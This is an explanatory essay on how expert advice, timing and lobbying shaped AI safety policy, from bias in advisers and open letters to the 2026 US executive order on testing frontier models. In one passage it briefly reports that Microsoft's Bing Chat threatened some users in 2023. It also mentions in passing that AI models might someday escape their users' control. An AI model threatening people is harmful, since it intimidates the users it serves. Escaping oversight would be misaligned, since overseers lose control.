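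Pielke regards open advocacy as healthy in a democracy. He objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. A legislator who knows that a witness wants licences for AI developers can allow for it, but she can't allow for a preference that the witness hides, and she may distrust the next scientist once she finds out. Pielke thinks one person can seldom act as an arbiter or honest broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he recommends committees. But committees can fail in the same way. He has accused the IPCC itself of stealth advocacy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*

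### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much an adviser's motives can matter. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. A decision-maker puts the chance of some serious danger at 10%. An independent expert would warn her with probability 0.7 if the danger is real. He would also warn her with probability 0.1 if it is not, because experts make mistakes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her belief after he warns her:

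(0.10 × 0.7) / (0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.07 / 0.16 ≈ 44%

An adviser with a stake in the outcome warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it is not. His warning raises her belief in the danger only to about 11%, because he would probably have given it even if there were no danger. He need not be lying, since he may have taken the job because he was already worried. He is also less likely than the independent expert to miss a real danger.

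| Who warns her | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent expert | 0.7 | 0.1 | 44% |
| An interested adviser | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| A second independent expert, after the first | 0.7 | 0.1 | 84% |
| Someone who merely repeats the first expert | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| A company head who would lose by warning | 0.3 | 0.01 | 77% |
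| An independent expert prone to false alarms | 0.7 | 0.3 | 21% |

The important figure is the ratio between the two middle columns. The independent expert is seven times as likely to warn when the danger is real as when it is not, while the interested adviser is barely more likely to. The company head seldom warns, and almost never when there is no danger, so his ratio is 30.

An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a bad plan in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. For example, a president learns much more when a general who usually favors war recommends against it than when the same general recommends it. The political scientist Randall Calvert worked out this logic in 1985, and *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied it to foreign policy.

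This works only if the listener knows which way the adviser's bias runs, and with AI companies that is unclear. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for first steps towards slowing AI development, he may have been risking his company's income. But talk of dangerous power can also impress investors, and strict rules can burden smaller rivals. Suppose the decision-maker thinks a chief executive is equally likely to lose by warning, like the company head in the table, or to gain by it, like the interested adviser. Then his warning moves her only from 10% to about 14%, much less than if she were sure he was speaking against his interest.

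A decision-maker has to guess the two probabilities in this calculation, and two people may guess differently about the same adviser. The starting belief matters just as much. Someone who thinks the chance of danger is one in a million will think it is about seven in a million after an independent warning, and will probably do nothing.

### Signatures

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

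Signatories of an open letter read the same papers, know one another, and may sign because a respected colleague has, so a long list of names is weaker evidence than it looks. In the worked example, a second independent warning raises the decision-maker's belief from 44% to 84%. If there were an even chance that the second expert was copying the first, belief would rise to only about 55%. The number of signatures also depends on how many people the organisers asked, and open letters do not usually list those who declined.

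Readers often fail to allow for agreement that comes from a shared source. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes experiments at the University of New South Wales in which people read articles about an invented tax policy. The experiments replicated a 2019 finding from Yale that people are as convinced when several articles share one original source as when the sources are independent. So an open letter probably persuades some readers more than it should. It is still stronger evidence than repetition, because a specialist who signs has presumably looked for flaws in the argument and not found a fatal one.

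The statement gave no probability of extinction, did not explain how it might happen and proposed no policy. This made it easier for people who disagreed about all three to sign, but left legislators with nothing specific to adopt.

### Briefing British lawmakers

The campaign group ControlAI has built its approach to legislators around that statement. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 one of its policy advisers, Leticia García Martínez, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. Members of the Commons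 typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and hardly anyone had time to study AI.

García Martínez found that if she began by saying that AI could cause human extinction, she would have to prove it, and she thought she lacked the authority to do so. She therefore quoted the 2023 statement and handed over the list of signatories. Parliamentarians would scan the list, and some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. She could then ask what had worried the people building the technology, and explain.

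Some parliamentarians objected that chief executives were hyping AI to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She answered that Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees of AI companies had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to speak publicly. Their case is like that of the company head in the worked example, but what they gave up is clearer. Giving up a job or money to speak is good evidence that someone is sincere, though a sincere person can still be wrong about the risks.

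One in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges an extinction risk from AI and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told her at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. She distrusted polite praise and judged her progress only by actions, such as signing, making introductions or sponsoring an event in Parliament.

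The evidence is still a campaigner's count of her own successes. The lawmakers who agreed to meet her were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored her emails. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have signed after only reading a letter, or whether the names persuaded them more than her conversation did. A backbencher also risks little by signing, and members of the devolved legislatures do not vote on UK-wide laws.

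The campaign text also asked for much less than ControlAI wants. In replies on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia, she described its plan for a new regulator and separate licences for training large models, running big computing facilities and building certain applications. The regulator could also ban the development of superintelligent systems. A lawmaker who accepts that extinction is possible may still reject these proposals. One reader said he increasingly met policymakers who partly understood the problem but were confused about what to do.

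García Martínez also heard doubts that a list of names could not remove. A staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that if a company's AI posed an unacceptable risk, its board would stop it. These people were relying on their own experience of chatbots and companies, which they may have trusted more than the opinion of a scientist they had never met. García Martínez tried to bring such beliefs into the open by asking questions, such as whether boards always prevent harm.

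### How experts build a consensus

Governments that want more than signatures from experts can ask them to work out together what the evidence supports. The *International AI Safety Report* is the most elaborate attempt to do this for AI so far. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on technical content and does not endorse policy. The nominating countries listed by Bengio and colleagues include China but not the United States. That could make it harder to persuade officials in Washington that the report also represents their experts' views.

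A separate team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists review early drafts, then companies, civil-society organisations, the panel and a group of senior advisers comment on a combined version. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government or company can veto a sentence. Bengio, as chair, has final responsibility.

The contributors disagree strongly with one another. The senior advisers include both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks the 2023 statement is wrong. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the writers. They can work on the same text partly because of a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any of them, including the chair. On contested questions, the writers tend to give a range. In the summary, they treat it as plausible that AI progress between now and 2030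 will slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically.

A forecast that covers all three possibilities can hardly be wrong, which protects the report's record, but it gives a finance minister little help. The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope. The first edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the second largely leaves such matters to other bodies, including the United Nations panel. Researchers who think those harms deserve the most attention may consider this unfair, however accurate the remaining chapters are.

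In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that the report collects evidence very well but does not form a consensus, and shouldn't try to. Preparing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to do the job instead. He rejects the international AI summits as too political. At the first, in 2023, US Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full spectrum of AI risk, while at the third, in 2025, her successor, J. D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

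His model is the IPCC. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors, considering discipline, region and gender. The authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, without voting. Where they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical ranges, describe rival interpretations, and attach dissenting comments. A minister reading such a report can see where the authors agree and where they don't.

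Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and that industry staff are prominent among its attendees and leaders. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. That seems optimistic, because another reviewer can replace one with a conflict, but if the companies fund much of a field, the conference may struggle to find enough people without ties to them. Bommasani wrote before the United Nations formed its panel, so the gap he describes may now be smaller. He also warns that rival consensus bodies could divide a field.

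### Whose papers international organisations cite

Even without a formal consensus, organisations tend to settle on a small group of trusted scientists. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) examined 230,737 papers that bodies such as the World Bank and the World Health Organization cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023. In each of 23 subjects, fewer than 5% of the cited authors accounted for 30% of the cited papers.

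Past influence strongly predicted future influence. Organisations cited 0.71% of all papers published since 2015, but more than 10% of those with a co-author who already had at least eight papers cited in policy documents. To check whether the topic explained this, Asatani and colleagues paired climate-modelling papers by the most influential scientists with papers by others on nearly identical subjects. Organisations had cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others. More than a third of these influential climate modellers had written for the IPCC.

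Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap. Quality may also explain some of it, since papers on the same subject can vary greatly. But an organisation that can't assess every paper may reasonably rely on names it knows, and newcomers with sound findings will then have to wait.

The pattern is weaker in AI. About 3.5% of cited authors in data science and AI produced 30% of the cited papers, compared with 0.62% in climate modelling, and the leading AI authors did not form one tight group of collaborators. A dispersed field gives more people a chance to be heard, but it also leaves officials without an obvious group to consult, which may be why so much depends on a few famous researchers such as Hinton and Bengio.

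Organisations often cite papers that large bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank have already cited. A government that finds the same conclusion in four international reports may therefore be reading reports that all rely on one research group's work.

### Can probabilities of catastrophe guide policy?

Officials often ask experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, and many experts answer with a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, published in AI as Normal Technology) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid strikes, but no such theory exists for AI. Or she can rely on her own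 judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ enormously.

In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, while the median among specialists in forecasting, known as superforecasters, was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

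A good forecasting record can't settle who is right about rare dangers, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. Because such events hardly ever happen, the two would score almost the same. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

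They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained risk estimate is not such a reason. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But they think forecasts can help with short-term, clearly defined questions, such as when AI will reach a given score on a test, because those forecasts can soon be checked.

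Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that everyone who discusses policy makes predictions, and that words such as "negligible" hide how confident the speaker is. Numbers also let people follow a changing situation. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while some newspapers told their readers that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

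The Ukraine forecast is impressive, but it concerned a familiar kind of event that happened within weeks, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts that people can soon check. Hickman is more convincing when she says that the exact distribution of extinction estimates matters less than identifying what might come before a catastrophe. Two people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still say in advance which events, such as an AI-enabled attack that shut down a power grid, would change their minds.

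Aryeh Englander, a reader, made a simpler objection in the comments on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, he asked, how could they be confident that restricting AI development would probably make it worse? Their essay contains a partial answer, that the burden of proof lies on people who want to limit freedom. That is a political principle that governments do not apply everywhere. García Martínez reminds lawmakers that makers of drugs, bridges and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them. Much of the dispute is about which of these presumptions should govern AI, a question that forecasts cannot settle.

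An estimate of extinction risk includes a guess about how people will respond. A minister who hears "3%" doesn't know whether it assumes that she will act, or how much a particular law would lower the risk. When she is deciding on that law, the size of that reduction matters more than the overall estimate.

Failed forecasts can also damage an adviser's credibility. In the worked example, a decision-maker who learns that an expert raises false alarms three times as often as she thought should lower her confidence in his next warning from 44% to 21%. She should also trust a scientist less if he predicted a disaster by a certain year and it didn't happen. But ten quiet years don't prove a scientist wrong if he put the chance at 3% by 2100, though an opponent can easily make it sound that way. Hickman thinks the same test should apply to sceptics, and that people who are repeatedly surprised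 by AI progress deserve less trust when they call it hype.

### When experts stop looking neutral

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks AI safety experts have lost an advantage they had in 2023, when they often gave politicians their first serious explanation of AI and attached their worries about safety to it. He credits this approach with the British government's decisions to found its testing institute and hold the Bletchley summit. By the time he wrote, after Vance's speech in Paris, politicians believed they already understood AI, sometimes wrongly, and had less use for experts who came to explain it.

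A legislator's aide could also look up whose side the professor was on, since many experts had argued publicly for or against a Californian bill on frontier models in 2024. Republicans had come to associate AI safety with President Biden. Leicht doubts that renaming it "AI security" would help, because officials would soon notice the same people asking for the same laws. An aide may treat an expert as the independent adviser in the worked example if the expert took the aide's side on the bill, and as the interested adviser if not. Two legislators who begin with the same doubts and hear the same warning would then end up at 44% and 11%.

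A reader of Leicht's essay pointed to a parallel in the debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favoured a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban was feasible. This weakened both the case for the treaty and the public's belief that scientists were objective.

Leicht was writing mainly about the United States, and his argument fits Britain less well. García Martínez expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently to her briefings, but found that their personal backgrounds mattered more than their parties. The Labour government kept the institute that the Conservatives had founded. British parties may still divide over AI if a costly law comes before Parliament.

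American politicians were divided by party in the research they read long before the argument about AI. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024) linked 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearings, and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks, to the scientific papers they cited. Only 5.5% of the papers that committees cited were cited under both Democratic and Republican control. Left- and right-leaning think tanks shared 5.2% of the papers they cited. The overlap was fairly stable over time, and was low even among documents on closely matched subjects.

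Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely as Republican-controlled ones to cite science. In a survey of roughly 3,500 officials and other political professionals, 96% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025), study co-author Dashun Wang said the parties engaged with the same research far less than he had expected.

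The 5% figure exaggerates the split, because a paper with only one citation can't have been cited by both sides. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, therefore looked only at papers with at least two citations. Of these, 6.7% had citations from both sides, compared with about 14% if party had made no difference. Partisanship therefore roughly halves an overlap that would have been small anyway. The data end before the debate about frontier models, and the researchers assigned each committee document to the majority party, although the minority also takes part in hearings.

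Computer science had particularly few shared citations, only 20–25% of the number expected by chance. The papers that both sides cited were also older, more prominent and less likely to be preprints than the rest. By contrast, much of the research on frontier models is new and has not yet been peer reviewed when legislators need it.

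## How timing decides which advice is used

A legislator can believe an adviser and still do nothing for years, because nobody in power is working on the subject. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied why policymakers suddenly take up some ideas. In the late 1970s he conducted 247 interviews with people who dealt with health and transport policy in Washington, and he published his findings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

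Kingdon described three streams that run through government more or less separately. In the problem stream, officials start to treat a condition as a problem, usually because a statistic worsens, a disaster happens or an existing programme draws complaints. In the proposal stream, academics, congressional staff and think tanks spend years sharing, combining and revising ideas. The ideas that last tend to be workable, affordable and consistent with the values of the people who would have to vote for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of staff, the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

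A policy window is a short period in which attention to a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Often one is missing. A disaster may create wide demand for action when nobody has a workable proposal, or a good proposal may wait through several administrations that have no use for it. Even when all three are present, somebody has to connect them. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and noticed that they usually had a solution first and then looked for a problem to attach it to. Some windows open on a timetable, such as when a law is about to expire or Congress writes its annual defence bill. Others open with a crisis and may close within weeks.

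The model is better for explaining decisions than for predicting them, because analysts usually recognise a window only after someone has used it. Kingdon also focused more on how subjects reach the agenda than on how policymakers settle the final wording.

### Pre-positioning

Pre-positioning means preparing proposals and relationships before a policy window opens. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that advocates worried about AI have plenty of proposals but have placed them badly.

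A proposal should be short enough to serve as the starting text for a negotiation and sound enough to withstand scrutiny. Staff working to a deadline need wording they can paste and edit, and once someone supplies a first draft, everyone else has to argue for changes to it. The author also needs an existing relationship with congressional staff, because members of Congress take cues from their own staff before they listen to outside experts. The official should also have met the idea before, so that she thinks of it when the problem becomes urgent and has already heard the objections.

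### Testing the claim on two crises

gabsherm argues that proposals written beforehand almost entirely determine the content of crisis legislation, and cites the 2008 bank rescue as an example. In that account, Congress built the rescue around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. This merges two documents. In April 2008 two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo known as "Break the Glass", about what to do if the banking system began to fail. Their main option was for the government to buy banks' mortgage securities, and one of the alternatives was to put capital directly into the banks. The three-page bill dates from September 2008, in the week after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

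The bill would have given the Treasury $700 billion and barred courts from reviewing how it spent the money. The House of Representatives rejected a much longer version on 29 September. Congress passed the law on 3 October, after adding oversight bodies, limits on executive pay and the release of the money in instalments. On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would buy up to $250 billion of banks' shares, and it never made the large purchases of mortgage securities that it had asked Congress to fund. The idea came from the early memo and the amount from the short bill, but Congress wrote most of the conditions, and the main plan lasted less than two weeks after the law passed.

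The second example is the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to recommend a strategy against cyberattacks. The commission published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020. Nine months later, investigators revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter US government networks. gabsherm says that a 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents drew heavily on the commission's work, and that the government carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations within five years.

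The commission had recommended a reporting law, but the dates suggest a different explanation for much of its success. House and Senate negotiators agreed on the annual defence bill on 3 December 2020, ten days before the SolarWinds attack became public. That bill contained about 25 of the recommendations, including a new national cyber director in the White House. The largest batch therefore passed in a regularly scheduled bill, before the crisis that supposedly created the opportunity. The reporting law took another 15 months, during which a ransomware attack closed a major fuel pipeline and Russia invaded Ukraine. The 80% figure also seems to include recommendations that were close to completion but not complete.

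The commission had advantages that few outside experts have. Four of its members were also in Congress and could put their own recommendations into a bill, and its staff published draft legal wording. gabsherm concedes that in every example the legislation came from relationships inside government.

The blog also picked these cases because they were successes. Nobody has counted the proposals that were ready when a crisis came but were ignored, and there must be many. Good timing also doesn't make advice any better. gabsherm's third case is the PATRIOT Act, which turned long-standing requests for surveillance powers into law about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People still dispute whether that was good advice.

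Dafoe could cite the bank rescue as evidence for his expectation that blueprints written many years ahead will fail. The Treasury abandoned its preferred plan, but its officials had already thought about the alternative, and the law defined the assets they could buy broadly enough to let them switch. Kashkari, who had helped to write the memo, ran the programme. The Solarium recommendations support the case for prewritten texts better. Hackers had been breaking into government networks for decades, most of the agencies already existed, and the commission was writing for the next year or two.

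A prewritten proposal therefore seems most useful when it is months old, deals with a familiar kind of harm, and changes an existing institution. An adviser drafting a treaty for AI systems that nobody has built is closer to the atomic planners of 1946, and Dafoe's argument is stronger in that case. A drafter can hedge by leaving definitions broad, but this gives more power to whoever holds office.

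### The window after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gave AI safety organisations a chance to influence policy. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that this opportunity was too small for what they tried to achieve with it. By December 2024, the governor of California had vetoed a bill on frontier models, and President Biden's executive order faced repeal under his successor. The EU had passed its AI Act but used up much political goodwill on it. Britain was the exception, since a new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

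Leicht thinks the window opened too soon because the dangers that most worried these organisations had not yet appeared. AI models could not yet help with large cyberattacks or escape their users' control, so advocates had to justify strict rules by describing harms that might come later. They usually hedged in writing, but people who heard the claims in short meetings or read about them in the press remembered the dire scenarios without the hedges. Some officials came to think that AI-assisted biological weapons were an urgent danger. When evidence then suggested that existing models added little to that danger, the advocates lost credibility.

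Early rules also immediately create paperwork and perceived barriers to new firms, while their benefit is the absence of a disaster years later. Leicht adds that the attempt to pass them created an organised opposition, whose members now know one another and have practised their arguments. He would have used the window to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which face less resistance than binding rules. When the next window opens, a government can take recommendations from a body that already has a reputation.

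His advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because the US institute came out of the same push as Biden's executive order and might not have existed without it. The warnings about biological risk may also have been early rather than wrong, since by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out this danger in their new models. But an official who had stopped listening in 2024 would have been unlikely to heed that news.

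Leicht admits that his argument depends on risks growing fairly smoothly, with visible warnings along the way. If a dangerous capability could arrive in one jump, with no smaller accident first, waiting for a better moment might mean acting too late.

### How much evidence to wait for

The evidence dilemma in the *International AI Safety Report* is a choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The first edition, in 2025, warned that a sudden leap in capabilities could make some harms impossible to prevent by the time the evidence was firm. It also described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on safeguards that take effect only when specific warning signs appear, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

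Many researchers and politicians have responded to the dilemma by asking for evidence first. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued in the essay *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should adopt highly committal policies only against risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They also proposed a blueprint matching policy responses to different future conditions, a form of pre-positioning. In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group developed the argument in *Science*, writing that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence.

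In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a reply to the 2024 essay, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence but think that a high standard of proof can prevent governments from gathering it. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers also study what they can measure, so they find explicit slurs in a chatbot's answers more easily than subtle bias. Unprecedented failures leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

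Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used the demand for evidence to delay action. They print three statements side by side and ask the reader to guess who made each one. The statements come from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", members of Congress who opposed the Californian AI bill in 2024, and a 1990 paper against action on climate change. Bommasani's essay had 17 authors, and Casper and colleagues report that five of them had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, including Meta, which the essay did not list.

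A sound argument can resemble a tobacco lobbyist's, so the comparison does not show that anyone on the AI side was stalling. A better test is whether people who ask for more evidence also support ways to get it. Casper and colleagues set out 15 goals for rules meant to produce evidence, and they find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more. The *Science* article would pass the test, since it also recommends policy that generates evidence. Both sides can accept rules that make companies test their models and report the results, but they may still disagree about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies can build.

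### Claude Mythos and the idea of licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology companies and banks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Fortune (2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that within two months the model had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software.

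President Trump's advisers had come into office opposed to Biden's policies on testing AI. They cared about the problem Mythos raised, because hackers with a similar model could attack banks and hospitals. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, led the work on a response and met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. Kingdon's streams were not very separate here, because the same company revealed the danger, discussed it with Wiles and later supported the government's proposal.

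On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering an order requiring companies to prove future models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, noted that this closely resembled the approach the administration had rejected. That evening Wiles wrote on X that the government was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026).

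Preparing a proposal in advance can't make up for a lack of political support. Licensing had been available as a proposal since 2023. Now a problem had arisen that suited it, and a senior official, Hassett, had suggested it on television. The idea was still dropped within the month, because the president and most of the people around him did not want it.

### The order that Trump did not sign

The administration's draft was much milder, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. Most of it directed agencies to improve the government's own computer security. The Treasury would also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers of those models could then choose to give the government access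 for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

Agencies spent weeks negotiating this text. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a dispute over who would test the models, with the Commerce Department defending CAISI's role against the intelligence agencies. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the draft resembled an earlier proposal by Kevin Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, but does not claim that officials used it. The section also extended agreements that CAISI already had with developers, so the drafters could have worked from those instead.

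Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support for the plan, while some other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters wrote to the president asking for mandatory testing. White House officials began giving companies the details on the night of Tuesday 19 May, according to Wendler, Nickel and colleagues (2026), in *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. On Wednesday the White House invited company leaders to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Trump called it off about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air.

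Most accounts of Trump's decision to pull the order begin with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until late March and still attended briefings on the order. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, drawing on the Washington Post and Politico, says that three officials went through the draft with Sacks and that he at first indicated he could accept it. Late on Wednesday night he began to object. On Thursday morning he called the president without telling even his own staff.

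Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* reports Sacks's arguments and the officials' replies. Sacks said that companies would feel compelled to get clearance even if it was described as voluntary, that reviews could delay even small updates, and that a future administration could use the system against the industry. Officials replied that the order covered only frontier models, not minor updates, and that it would not bind a future president. Their last point is a good one, since Trump had revoked Biden's order. Their answer to Sacks's first argument was weaker, because a company that sells to the government may find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

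Reporters disagree about when the other callers spoke to Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sacks spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. A Greek summary of the Washington Post's story, enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, cites a source who said Musk and Zuckerberg called later, after Trump had talked to Sacks and others and decided not to sign. Musk wrote on X that he spoke to Trump only after the decision and did not know what was in the order.

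Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation". Semafor reports that the industry's appeal worked because it reached sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Politico, according to Gizmodo, also mentioned a more mundane reason, that several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

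### The order of 2 June

Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the proposal, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the White House that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were only getting more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday 1 June, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump approved a shorter period of access that night and signed the order the next day.

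| Adviser | Position in May 2026 | Reported part in the last days |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Former White House AI adviser | Objected to Trump directly, then took part in the 1 June meeting and supported the result |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta | Warned Trump against the order, though accounts differ on when |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI and SpaceX | Spoke to Trump, by his own account after the decision |
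| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director, National Economic Council | Pushed for the clause against licensing |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Led the policy and helped to revive it |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Helped to revive it and attended the 1 June meeting |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Briefed Sacks on the draft and helped to revive it |

None of these accounts names an independent AI researcher among the people who advised Trump in those two weeks. Such researchers had their influence earlier and indirectly, through the tests that had shown what Mythos could do and the practice of testing models before release.

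The leaked draft is almost identical to the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The signed text cuts the government's period of access from up to 90 days to up to 30 and adds the Commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the framework voluntary, and credits him and Baasch with pushing for the ban on licensing. But the leaked draft already contained the ban and the voluntary framework. The two men may have won those points earlier in May, or the source may have given them too much credit.

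The change to 30 days is one of the clearer recorded cases of influence on AI policy. Sacks had objected to the longer period, the text was changed in his favor within two weeks, and he then called the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. Companies had also pushed for a shorter period, asking for 14 days. With a 90-day period, reviews would have overlapped. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote a policy analyst who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months.

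It's less clear what the order achieved. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked Insurance Journal what the government proposed to do with a model it received 30 days early. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts little change in companies' practice because most of the major developers already let CAISI test their models. This fits the inertia that DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities, since the advice that was adopted added to an existing routine.

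Late advice did better in May 2026 than Kingdon's model might suggest. The officials who wanted the order had to agree on a text across several departments, which took weeks, while Sacks needed only to raise doubts with one person who had not yet signed. An adviser who wants to stop or trim a proposal can therefore wait until the last hours if the decision-maker will take the call, but one who wants something new usually has to start long before. Speaking last also carries a risk. Officials whom Sacks had surprised revived the order, at first without him, and he ended up supporting most of the text he had blocked.

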